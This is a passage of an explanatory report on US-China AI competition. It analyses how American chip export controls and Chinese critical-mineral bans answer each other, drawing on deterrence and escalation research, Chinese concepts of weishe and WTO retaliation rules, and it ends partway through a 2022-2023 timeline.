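# Cross-domain retaliation and escalation risk in US-China AI competition

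## What is cross-domain retaliation, and what can each side withhold?

Cross-domain retaliation means answering another state's move in one field by penalising it in a different field. The United States and China have done this for several years in their contest over artificial intelligence (AI). On 2 December 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules against China's chip industry. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), its Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist. The next day, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) stopped sales to the United States, "in principle", of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard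 materials such as synthetic diamond. Chipmakers need gallium and germanium, and arms manufacturers use antimony in ammunition and night-vision goggles.

A domain, in this usage, is a field in which one state can act on another, such as chips, minerals, tariffs, cyber operations or military force. A state may retaliate in a different domain because it cannot reply in kind. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study of escalation for the US Air Force, notes that this can happen when the two sides' capabilities and weak points do not match. China sold no advanced AI chips whose loss would have hurt American buyers, but it could withhold gallium.

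The ministry's notice does not mention chips. Officials cited national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, so the evidence that the ban was retaliation comes from its timing and from Beijing's conduct at other times. *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged that this was the first time China had aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone, and the first time it had used them as a direct response to technology controls. *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, by CSIS researchers Luck and Gray, compared four episodes from August 2020 to February 2025 and found that Chinese controls often followed a US measure within days.

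The ban's purpose is harder to determine because the ministry stated no demand. Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of threats or costs to make someone act or reverse a step already taken. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a guide to Schelling's ideas, distinguishes them by the timing of punishment. A deterrer will punish if the other side acts, while a compeller usually punishes until it does. The mineral ban came a day after the December rules, too late to deter them. It could have been compellence, if Beijing meant to keep it in force until Washington backed down. It could also have been an attempt at cross-domain deterrence, using mineral restrictions to warn against the next round of chip controls.

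The American rules fit neither word well. The Bureau of Industry and Security said they were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI for war and impair its effort to build its own chip industry, and it named no step Beijing could take to get them lifted. Schelling put taking or denying something without the other side's consent in a separate category, brute force. As Biddle explains, brute force differs from coercion because the target has no decision to make. In December 2024, then, Washington was mostly trying to deny China a capability, while Beijing was mostly trying to punish the United States. This matters for bargaining because a state can easily trade away a punishment, but trading away a denial defeats its original purpose. Both governments made the distinction less clear in 2025, when they began to trade export controls for one another.

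RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a dispute that crosses a threshold at least one party considers significant, and notes that trade disputes can escalate as well as wars. Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity. China had required licences for gallium and germanium exports since the summer of 2023, so its December ban was a vertical step. Horizontal escalation is a widening of scope. RAND uses the term only for geography, but *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), also counts moves into another domain, which is the more useful sense here. The December ban was horizontal in both senses. It extended a dispute about chips to minerals, and it made traders in any country legally liable if they passed Chinese-origin material to an American buyer.

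Thresholds depend on perception, and the two sides may not see the same ones. US officials presented the December rules as an update to controls from October 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), Chinese observers had come to regard the whole series of US measures as a "technology blockade".

### What the United States and its allies can withhold

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of big tables of numbers. Developers link many thousands of specialised chips, each of which does thousands of these operations at once. The same hardware then runs the finished model for its users, a stage called inference. Access to chips therefore limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can try and how many customers it can serve. Memory matters almost as much as the processor,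 because a processor sits idle until its data arrives. High-bandwidth memory, stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor, shortens this delay, which is why the December 2024 package covered it.

Producing one of these chips takes several industries working in sequence, and the United States and its allies lead most of them. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips. Designers depend on software from a few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The machines that etch, coat and inspect silicon wafers come largely from the United States and Japan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron lead in high-bandwidth memory. Each of these stages is a chokepoint,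 a part of a supply chain that one state or its firms dominate and that others cannot soon replace.

China's share of the chip supply chain is smallest in the earliest stages. Evertiq, in *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), put China's share at 6% in chip design and 3% in design software and licensed circuit designs, compared with 24% in wafer fabrication and 30% in assembly, testing and packaging, where China led the world. These figures understate China's exposure to US controls because they cover all chips, while the controls target the newest.

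Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them legally. Some rent computing power from data centres in other countries (remote access), and others buy smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggling, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). US officials are now scrutinising both routes. Rental adds to what Washington can withhold, because a Chinese company that trains its models on rented chips abroad has no fallback if the data centre operator has to cut it off.

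### What China can withhold

China's strength is at the other end of the supply chain, in raw and refined critical minerals. These are minerals that matter to industry or defence and have few suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment counted 24 for which China meets more than half of US demand. China's hold comes mostly from refining, and less from its ore deposits.

Gallium is the clearest case. Refiners obtain nearly all of it as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so supply can't be increased just by opening a gallium mine. China made 99% of the world's primary, low-purity gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The United States has produced none since 1987 and imports everything it uses. Only 18% of the gallium metal it imported between 2021 and 2024 came directly from China, while Canada, Japan and Germany together supplied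 about two thirds. Given China's share of primary output, much of that metal must have originated in China. A ban on direct sales alone would have missed it, which explains why the ministry extended liability to traders in other countries.

Graphite is used in battery anodes, steelmaking and lubricants. China mined an estimated 82% of the world's natural graphite in 2025, according to *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026), and the United States mined none. China's share of processing is even higher. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT) reports in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) that China processes 94% of battery-grade graphite.

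Rare earths are 17 metals whose most valuable use is in permanent magnets, which turn the motors in cars, drones, robots and fighter aircraft. China's share rises at each stage of production. It mines about 60% of magnet rare earths and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets (International Energy Agency (IEA), *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, 2026). Its share of refining, the step in between, was 85% in 2025, down from more than 90% in 2023 after projects started in the United States and output rose in Malaysia (IEA, *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security*, 2026). The United States relied on imports for 67% of most rare earths in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. It relied on imports for 100% of the scarcer heavy rare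 earths, and all its imports of one of them, terbium, came from China between 2021 and 2024 (USGS, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, 2026).

Gallium and rare earths cost buyers little. The United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, and the IEA calculates that a car would cost about 0.1% more if rare earth prices tripled. But a carmaker that cannot get magnets cannot finish the car, so a refusal to sell hurts much more than a tax on the same goods. Some carmakers did cut or halt production after China put controls on seven heavy rare earths in April 2025. The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if Beijing fully applied the wider rare earth controls that it announced in October 2025 and then suspended. The likely loss would be smaller, because that figure is the value of all the exposed output. This leverage may not last once buyers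 start looking for other suppliers.

China also has direct leverage over AI infrastructure because it makes large numbers of the electrical transformers that data centres need. Luck and Gray list this among the American weaknesses that planners of chip controls should take into account.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union traded too little for either to do much damage by stopping. Strategists worried instead about escalation dominance, the ability to raise the stakes to a level the other side cannot match without unacceptable harm to itself. RAND researchers thought even a much stronger power could rarely attain true dominance, because a weaker opponent nearly always has some way to escalate. With Chinese firms short of advanced chips and American firms short of magnets, it is hard to see how either government could be confident of having it.

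### The American instruments

An export control bans the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a government licence for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department its current powers over exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these powers to write detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

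The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which sellers may not ship controlled goods, and often ordinary goods, without a licence. The US added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, although many of the newer entries involved shipments to Russia.

The foreign direct product rule is an extraterritorial control that covers goods made in other countries. If a foreign factory uses certain US technology, software or equipment to make a product, the bureau can require a US licence for its sale, even if neither seller nor buyer is American. Washington claimed authority over ASML's machines in this way until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The December 2024 package added two more such rules, one for chipmaking equipment bound for China and one for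 equipment that involves particular firms on the Entity List. Those firms have a "Footnote 5" mark beside their names (Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). Under these two rules, any US-origin chip inside the equipment, however minor, is enough to bring it under American jurisdiction, and few modern machines would be exempt.

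Tariffs rest on other laws and withhold access to American customers. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, the US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign practice and tax imports in response. One such investigation, into excess manufacturing capacity, was due to finish by the end of 2026. Tariffs are the broadest American tool because they can apply to toys and furniture as easily as to electronics, and the hardest to use discreetly because importers pay a published rate.

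### The Chinese instruments

China built much of its export control system by studying the American one. Its Export Control Law of 2020 put scattered rules into a single framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Article 44 provides for enforcement abroad, and Article 48 permits countermeasures against a country that abuses export controls to the detriment of China's security or interests. Detailed regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024. They gave the Ministry of Commerce authority over transit and re-export through other countries, and the ministry used the regulations two days later for the gallium ban. It is doubtful that the ministry can police traders in other countries, because Beijing is only starting to build the staff, habits and fear that make Washington's extraterritorial rules work, and Washington has had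 decades to do so.

The ministry also keeps two lists of foreign companies. Exporters in China may not ship dual-use goods to firms on its export control list. The unreliable entity list, which dates from 2020, covers foreign firms that the ministry believes endanger China's security or unfairly cut off Chinese customers. The ministry can bar these firms from trading with China or investing there. In response to the American tariffs of April 2025, it added 28 US companies to the export control list and 17 to the unreliable entity list, by Luck and Gray's count.

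China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets officials penalise people and organisations that help to make or carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers discriminatory. Officials can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and prohibit dealings with them. Chinese firms can also sue those who comply with such measures, so a multinational company that obeys an American rule may face a lawsuit in China.

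China can also retaliate through antitrust investigations and security reviews. On 9 December 2024, six days after the mineral ban, its market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over a merger that the regulator had approved with conditions in 2020. In May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China declared that Micron's products had failed a network security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Both agencies do this kind of work in normal times, so Beijing can say that a case has nothing to do with trade.

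### Why licences allow quiet changes

A US exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security with details of the item, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau consults other departments, and officials approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. In China, the exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce and has to explain who will use the goods and for what. These applications also give the state useful information. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese policymakers used the licences of 2023 and 2024 to measure how much was leaving the country and to see which industries were affected. By the time of the ban, they had a fair idea of where it would do damage.

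Neither system requires officials to treat similar applications consistently over time, and officials can tighten controls by processing applications slowly. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a US licence, and a third reported more than 300. More than half said they had lost business as a result. It is unclear how much of the delay was policy and how much was due to an overloaded office, and customers in China have no way to find out.

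The bureau can also tell a company by private letter that a product now needs a licence. In 2025 it used such letters to stop sales to China of chip design software and of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military use. It also suspended licences it had already granted for aviation equipment and machine tools that year. China has used similar methods for longer. Before 2023 it mostly punished trading partners by holding up their goods without announcing any restriction, as it did with Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Philippine bananas in 2012.

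Governments can also loosen controls through licensing. When the two governments reached a settlement in June 2025, China promised to issue licences for rare earths, and the United States agreed to license a reduced-power Nvidia chip, the H20. China kept its licensing requirement and changed only how it meant to apply it, which makes such a concession easy to offer and to withdraw.

A suspension with an end date offers a similar choice. After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce at Busan in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 November 2026. On 24 November 2026, weeks after new US limits on China's access to advanced chips, the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when other parts of the truce also expire. If the ministry had done nothing, the ban would have returned, and Beijing would have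 retaliated without announcing a new restriction, as The Straits Times observed. Beijing will have the same option when the extension ends in January.

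## What does research on deterrence say about threats across domains?

The suspension of China's mineral ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, but China has extended it to 10 January 2027. The possibility that the ban will return may discourage Washington from tightening chip controls before then. If it does, that would be an example of cross-domain deterrence, in which a threat in one domain prevents a move in another. Strategists developed the idea to protect satellites and computer networks, and nearly all their writing on it concerns war, so only some of it applies to trade.

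### How the Pentagon came to the subject

States practised cross-domain deterrence long before the term existed. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) gives the example of ancient Greece, where Sparta used its army and Athens its navy to try to deter each other, but war broke out anyway. Cold War theorists had less need for the term because their main problem, using nuclear weapons to prevent nuclear war, involved a single domain.

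By the late 2000s American forces depended on satellites and computer networks that they could not easily defend. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile. Threatening to shoot down Chinese satellites in return was a weaker deterrent because China's forces relied on satellites less, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it could credibly threaten something else. In 2010 its office for nuclear, missile defence, space and cyber policy set up a working group, the Cross-Domain Deterrence Initiative, and gave academics and industry experts classified briefings on each field. The lack of precedent worried participants most. States had used these weapons against each other too rarely for anyone to know what a given move meant, so a step intended to calm a crisis might provoke the other side to strike first.

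The Pentagon's Minerva Initiative then paid for about a decade of academic research. Lindsay and Gartzke surveyed the field in an edited volume, *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019), whose abstract dates the concept slightly earlier, to the end of the George W. Bush administration. Their later book, *Elements of Deterrence*, sets out their own views. Its outline lists thirteen chapters, one of which is about trade.

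Researchers have not agreed on what a domain is. Manzo (2011), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, used the Pentagon's list of land, sea, air, space and cyberspace and described two ways an attack can cross domains. In the first, the weapon and the target are in different domains, as when a land-based missile destroys a satellite. In the second, the intended consequences occur in a different domain from the target. Jamming a satellite to blind warships is cross-domain in this second sense even if the jammer is also in orbit.

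The organisers of a 2013 Johns Hopkins University workshop on China defined domains as categories of weapons effects, such as nuclear, conventional, space and cyber. *Cross-Domain Deterrence in US–China Strategy* (Scouras, Smyth and Mahnken, 2014) explains that they deliberately left out trade, aid and diplomacy. They thought non-military tools might be central to deterring some cyber and space attacks, but judged them more useful against less violent threats. In 2014, participants in a seminar at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, started from a definition that allowed for economic sanctions, according to *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince, 2015). *2015 Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Report* (Juarez, 2016) records that the field still had no authoritative definition when the seminar met again in November 2015.

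The choice of definition affects who seems to have crossed a line first. Under the Johns Hopkins definition, neither a chip control nor a gallium ban belongs to any domain. If Manzo's second definition is extended to trade, the American chip controls were cross-domain from the start, because Washington interfered with commerce to affect Chinese military power. A Chinese official could then argue that the mineral ban of December 2024 did not widen the dispute. The looser usage, in which chips and minerals are separate domains, suits a contest in which each side searches the other's supply chains for weak points, but it is a convention that no body of research has established.

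### Why more tools make threats harder to read

A wider choice of tools helps a state because it can pick the one that hurts its opponent most or itself least. Researchers' main concern is communication. Lindsay and Gartzke distinguish two aims that people usually group together as deterrence. "Winning" means getting the outcome a state wants, by fighting if necessary. "Warning" means making clear to the opponent what would follow from a given act, so that neither has to fight.

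Few tools are equally good at deterring an attack and defeating one. American troops in South Korea are a convincing warning because they cannot leave quickly if an attack begins. Aircraft are very good at destroying an army in the open, but they are a less convincing warning because their commander can send them home. Hackers gain most from secrecy, because a victim who learns of an intrusion will close the hole, so they have very little they can use as a threat. A later article, *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020), adds cost as a third consideration. Governments want threats that opponents believe, forces that win and spending they can afford, and they generally have to give up some of one to get more of another.

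Export licensing involves a similar trade-off. Everyone can see a published ban, including buyers who will start looking for other suppliers. Slow licensing does less harm to the country using it and is easier to deny, but the target can't tell whether the office is delaying on purpose or is just overloaded, so the delays hurt it without giving much warning.

Having more disputes and more tools also makes each move harder to interpret. If two governments have one quarrel and one tool each, it is easy to guess what a measure is answering. With five quarrels and five tools there are 25 possible pairings, and an official who sees a new customs inspection has to work out which one applies. Lindsay and Gartzke explain this using information theory, in which the more states a system can be in, the more information an observer needs to know which one it is in. Sending more messages doesn't necessarily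 help, because theorists of costly signals point out that a message is informative only if a bluffer would not have sent it. In *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*, an early CSIS paper on the subject, Lewis notes that opponents may misinterpret a threat or not feel threatened by it at all.

Lindsay and Gartzke argue that when a state deters one course of action, its rival has a reason to look for another. They call this designing around the barrier, a phrase from the Cold War scholars George and Smoke. In 1940, for example, the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain. Germany first tried to defeat the Royal Air Force to expose the navy, and when that failed it turned to submarines. Lindsay and Gartzke also argue that many of today's low-level provocations, such as hacking and the harassment of ships, are a by-product of successful deterrence, because states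 that dare not risk a major war compete in areas where nobody has drawn a clear line.

That argument is plausible but hard to test. If both an absence of provocations and a stream of small ones are taken as evidence that deterrence is working somewhere, few observations would count against it. The argument also needs care when applied to the chip dispute. Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad are working around US export controls, but Washington designed those controls to deny them chips, and their success does not depend on anyone believing a threat. The idea of designing around a threat fits the truce better. The two governments have suspended particular tariffs and bans, so each has a reason to apply pressure through measures the truce does not list, such as investigations of individual companies.

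### When does a reply escalate?

Schelling observed that governments tend to respond to each other in kind, or "in the same currency", and that a direct connection between an offence and its punishment helps the offender see why it is being punished and predict what would happen if it repeated the offence. Manzo infers from this that a threat is more credible when it is connected and proportionate to the act it is meant to prevent.

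In his example, the United States warns that it will respond to attacks on its reconnaissance satellites by bombing the attacker's air defences. American planners see this as a measured reply, because they would need to fly spy planes over the country to replace the satellites, and the planes cannot get through while the air defences work. The other government has only disabled some machines in orbit, but it sees bombs falling on its territory. Unless it understood the American reasoning beforehand, it is likely to dismiss the threat as illogical and then regard the bombing as an arbitrary escalation.

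Manzo argues that an action's real-world effects, wherever they occur, should determine whether it is escalatory and what reply is appropriate. An attack in space or cyberspace can range from a nuisance to a crippling blow, so the domain is a poor guide to its severity. He notes that a reply in kind can therefore be too weak. If China destroyed an American satellite and the United States destroyed a Chinese one, the exchange would look even, but China's forces would have lost less because they used satellites less. The appropriate reply also depends on the setting, since an act that would be alarming in a crisis may be proportionate in a limited war.

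This is difficult because two governments have to agree on what the effects are. Manzo concedes that a reply in another domain is probably the hardest kind to judge, since it requires a common standard for comparing unlike things. Vince's notes mention some historical evidence that cross-domain moves appear escalatory to some adversaries, but they do not name the cases. Juarez reports that seminar participants a year later considered it essential to know in advance when the other side would find a reply disproportionate. Mallory's RAND paper, *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, adds that the public is more likely to accept a threat as legitimate if it seems proportionate. The paper also sketches an imaginary nine-step path from an online trolling campaign to the use of nuclear weapons, which moves between domains and skips thresholds but includes no trade measures.

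Honest estimates of proportionality could differ widely, as in the case of China's gallium ban. American buyers spend very little on the metal, so measured by the value of lost trade, the ban was a very small response to controls that cost American chip companies billions of dollars in sales. Measured by the output that would stop if the metal ran out, the ban could be a larger blow than the chip controls. Measured by lasting harm to national power, the American controls may be much more serious, but nobody will be able to measure that harm for years. Manzo's test is sensible, but Washington and Beijing could both apply it in good faith and each conclude that the other had escalated.

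### One Chinese word for deterrence and compellence

Chinese military writers use the word *weishe*, which is usually translated as "deterrence". Cheng (2011), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, showed in "Chinese Views on Deterrence" that it also covers compellence. The Chinese military's encyclopedia defines a strategy of weishe as displaying or threatening to use military power "in order to compel an opponent to submit". A textbook by two Chinese generals gives weishe two roles, dissuading an opponent from doing something and persuading an opponent to do something. *Understanding Weishe* (Rice 2025) found the same two roles in more recent Chinese texts.

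Chinese writers also distinguish less sharply between threatening and acting. American strategists tend to think deterrence has failed once fighting begins. In the texts that Cheng and Rice describe, weishe continues during a war, and can include a limited strike if it is meant to make the enemy give up. Cheng also reports that strategic weishe uses a broader set of tools, drawing on "comprehensive national power", which includes the economy, diplomacy and science as well as the armed forces.

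The Chinese concept of weishe covers both compellence and deterrence, which weakens the case for classifying China's December 2024 mineral ban as only one of them. An official who thinks in terms of weishe can use one measure both to press for the reversal of a US action and to warn against repeating it. Deterrence may have been part of the ban's purpose even though the punishment came first. American analysts who sort each Chinese measure into one category may be imposing a distinction that its designers did not consider.

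The inference shouldn't go much further, because these are military texts, the Ministry of Commerce writes China's mineral notices, and none of the texts shows that the ministry's officials consult them. Rice finds that Chinese strategists mostly give economic and other non-military tools a supporting role, shaping conditions in peacetime and reinforcing military pressure later. Rice says the military practises weishe in five domains: nuclear, conventional, space, information and "People's War" (mass mobilisation). Trade is not among them. At the Johns Hopkins workshop, the organisers asked experts how well the United States understood Chinese views of deterrence. Their answers mostly settled around "limited confidence", and several warned that doctrine would not determine what leaders did in a crisis.

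The mixture of deterrence and compellence also appears outside China. Schelling used "coercion" to cover both. Lindsay and Gartzke give the example of a robber who says "stay back and toss over your wallet or I'll shoot", which deters and compels at once. They also note that governments like to present their own threats as defensive, so one government may see a policy as deterrence while the other sees it as compellence.

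A different contrast, over how far leaders can control a crisis, may matter more for escalation. Juarez reports a view among the Livermore panellists that American and Russian strategists have long treated a crisis as having its own momentum, while Chinese strategists assume that leaders start and control conflicts by deliberate choice. Cheng likewise found less concern about unintended wars in the Chinese military. Leaders who believe they can stop at any point are likely to take steps that leaders who fear losing control would avoid.

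### When is a threat enough?

A simple calculation shows what a deterrent threat requires. Suppose a government values a possible move at v. Its rival will punish it with probability p1 if it makes the move and p0 if it holds back. The harm from punishment is r, in the same units as v.

Making the move brings an expected v − p1 × r. Holding back brings −p0 × r. The government should hold back if the second figure is higher, which simplifies to this condition:

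(p1 − p0) × r > v

Whether the threat works therefore depends on how much more likely punishment becomes if the government goes ahead. Suppose that v is 10, r is 30 and p1 is 0.4. If the rival never punishes restraint, p0 is 0 and the left side is 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is more than 10, so the threat works. If there is a 0.2 chance of punishment even after restraint, the left side falls to 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the threat fails, even though punishment for going ahead is just as severe and just as likely as before. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values for chip controls.

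With the other figures fixed, deterrence fails once p0 rises above about 0.07, so even a little mistrust can defeat it. A harsher punishment can offset some mistrust. At a p0 of 0.2, for example, any r above 50 restores deterrence. But if p0 equals p1, the left side is zero and no punishment is large enough, because holding back doesn't make punishment less likely.

Assurance, the promise that punishment will not follow compliance, is meant to reduce p0. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have neglected it in favour of threats. They cite an earlier review of 15 cases of American coercive diplomacy that found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes, even though few countries could doubt American power. They attribute this to power making threats more believable and promises of restraint less believable.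 Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply in 2002 and 2003 if he expected Washington to seek his removal anyway. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after Washington assured it that it would not seek to overthrow its government, although the United States joined a military campaign against that government in 2011.

A survey asked American citizens about an imaginary confrontation with China. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. A record of past restraint made China's assurances more believable, while giving it more power strengthened its threats but weakened its assurances. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, calls this problem the "assurance dilemma," in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable also make the assurance harder to trust. The survey's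 respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what officials would do.

The condition helps explain why American chip controls are unlikely to deter Beijing from anything. Washington designed them to deny China a capability, and if Chinese leaders expect new controls however they behave, p0 is close to p1. Chinese threats to restrict minerals can fail for the same reason. American officials who believe that China will restrict minerals sooner or later, to keep industry at home or to prepare for a conflict, have little reason to hold back on chip controls.

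Mistaken punishment, like a broken promise, makes restraint less worthwhile. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), written with cyberattacks in mind, models a defender who sees only an unreliable signal of who carried out an attack. Some of the guilty therefore escape punishment, which lowers p1, and some of the innocent are punished, which raises p0. Governments seldom hide tariffs, but Washington may not know whether Beijing is protecting AI chip smugglers. If it punishes Beijing for smuggling that Beijing tried to stop, Beijing has less reason to keep trying.

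### What trade law requires

Trade lawyers dealt with retaliation in a different field before the Pentagon did. Under the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that wins a case may suspend some of its own trade obligations if the loser does not comply. Under Article 22.3, the winner should first suspend obligations in the sector where the violation took place. If that is not practicable or effective, it may do so in another sector under the same agreement. If that is not practicable or effective either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement, for instance by withdrawing protection for intellectual property in a dispute about goods. Article 22.4 requires the suspension to be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators settle disagreements over the amount.

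Ecuador used these rules against the European Union over bananas. It was the world's largest banana exporter, and WTO panels had found that the EU's import system discriminated against its fruit. Ecuador bought relatively little from Europe, and much of that was machinery and materials its industries needed, so higher tariffs would have hurt Ecuador more than the EU. It asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million a year, including some on services and intellectual property. In March 2000 the arbitrators allowed $201.6 million, and let Ecuador extend the suspension to intellectual property if goods and wholesale services could not cover the full amount. Ecuador never carried out the suspension, and the two sides reached a settlement in April 2001.

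Like Schelling's advice, these rules begin with a reply in kind, but Ecuador's case shows why a weaker party may need to retaliate in another field. China was in a similar position over chips. Trade lawyers also have the common standard that Manzo found missing, because arbitrators turn the harm into a sum of money. Article 22.8 requires the suspension to end once the offending measure is gone or the parties have found another solution. The rules push p0 in the deterrence condition towards zero.

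Lawyers, however, draw the boundaries between domains differently from strategists. Article 22.3 treats all goods as a single sector, so answering a chip control with a mineral ban would be retaliation within the same sector. An antitrust case against Nvidia would fall outside the article's scheme.

Washington and Beijing have not followed this procedure in their contest over chips and minerals. Article 23 bars members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules and then retaliating, but both governments have defended their export controls on grounds of national security, for which the WTO agreements make exceptions. The organisation's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after Washington blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing. That leaves the two governments to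 judge equivalence themselves.

### How far the military lessons carry over

Lindsay and Gartzke remark that the threat of massive nuclear retaliation has little bearing on fixing tariff levels. Other ideas from deterrence research apply unevenly to trade, partly because governments can reverse trade measures. China's Ministry of Commerce suspended a mineral ban in 2025 with a one-page notice, whereas a destroyed satellite cannot be restored. This reversibility makes threats of punishment more credible, because a government that imposes a ban is not committing itself permanently. It also weakens assurances, because the same ministry can restore the ban just as easily. Negotiators can exchange one suspension for another, which is a form of issue linkage, but neither side can be sure the other's suspension will last. Some effects of a ban are also harder to reverse than the ban itself, since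 a buyer who has paid to set up another source of gallium may not come back when the ban ends.

Economic retaliation falls mostly on companies, whereas punishment in a war usually falls on the state whose behaviour the punisher wants to change. When China withholds magnets, carmakers lose production, and the American officials who decide on chip controls feel the loss only if the carmakers complain loudly enough. The r in the condition is the cost as those officials perceive it. If they feel only a third of a loss of 30, then r is 10, and even with p0 at zero the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4, well short of the 10 it has to exceed. Companies with good access to the White House can raise r. The punisher's companies lose sales too, but China's gallium exporters were selling so little to the United States that Beijing could maintain its ban at almost no cost. This makes the ban more credible than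 a threat that would bankrupt a domestic industry.

The order of events also differs. Mallory's summary of the classic texts lists what a deterrent threat needs, including that the target notices it, understands it and receives it in time, which assumes that the threat comes first. Beijing announced its gallium ban without first saying what would trigger it. That is normal in compellence, although it looks like a failure of deterrence or no deterrence at all. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that a small war can similarly serve as a form of negotiation, because each side learns how damaging a larger one would be and how much the other cares. Washington can learn more about its dependence from a few months of scarce minerals than from a warning, without any loss of life.

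When a government punishes first, for example by imposing a ban, p1 is close to 1, because the target is already being harmed and expects the harm to continue if it does nothing. With v at 10 and r at 30, the pressure works as long as p0 is below about 0.67, compared with 0.07 in the earlier example. So compellence by action can work despite much more mistrust than a threat can. But a government usually loses more by withdrawing a policy it has announced than it would have by never adopting it, which raises v. If v is 25, p0 must stay below about 0.17.

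The target also has to know what would count as compliance, and China's ministry did not specify this on 3 December 2024. American officials who wanted the gallium ban lifted could have withdrawn the previous day's rules, withdrawn all the chip controls since 2022, or only promised not to add more, but they had no way of knowing which would have been enough.

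## How did the two sides answer each other from 2022 to mid-2025?

The gallium ban of December 2024 came two years into an exchange that began when Washington tried to keep China from buying or making the most advanced AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that exporters would need a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips, computers that contained them, or goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. Exporters would also need a licence to sell to any factory in China that made advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing) or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories would probably be refused. Americans also needed a licence to support production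 at any of these factories.

The bureau made a second, more conventional threat the same day. Its inspectors check where sensitive goods end up, and some governments had been delaying the checks. Under the new policy, a firm whose government delayed a check for 60 days would go on the Unverified List, a warning list, and after another 60 days the bureau could move it to the Entity List. The bureau immediately put 31 organisations on the Unverified List. Beijing could avert the penalties by allowing the checks. It let a number of them go ahead, and that December the bureau took some two dozen Chinese firms off the Unverified List. Neither government attached such clear terms to the chip and mineral controls that followed.

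### China's first answers, 2023

Beijing took nearly six months to respond publicly to the chip rules. Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at CSIS, described three Chinese moves in *Time* magazine in July 2023. In one, which had no announcement or date, China's competition authority had in effect stopped approving mergers that involved American chip companies with business in China. Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower was by then six months behind schedule.

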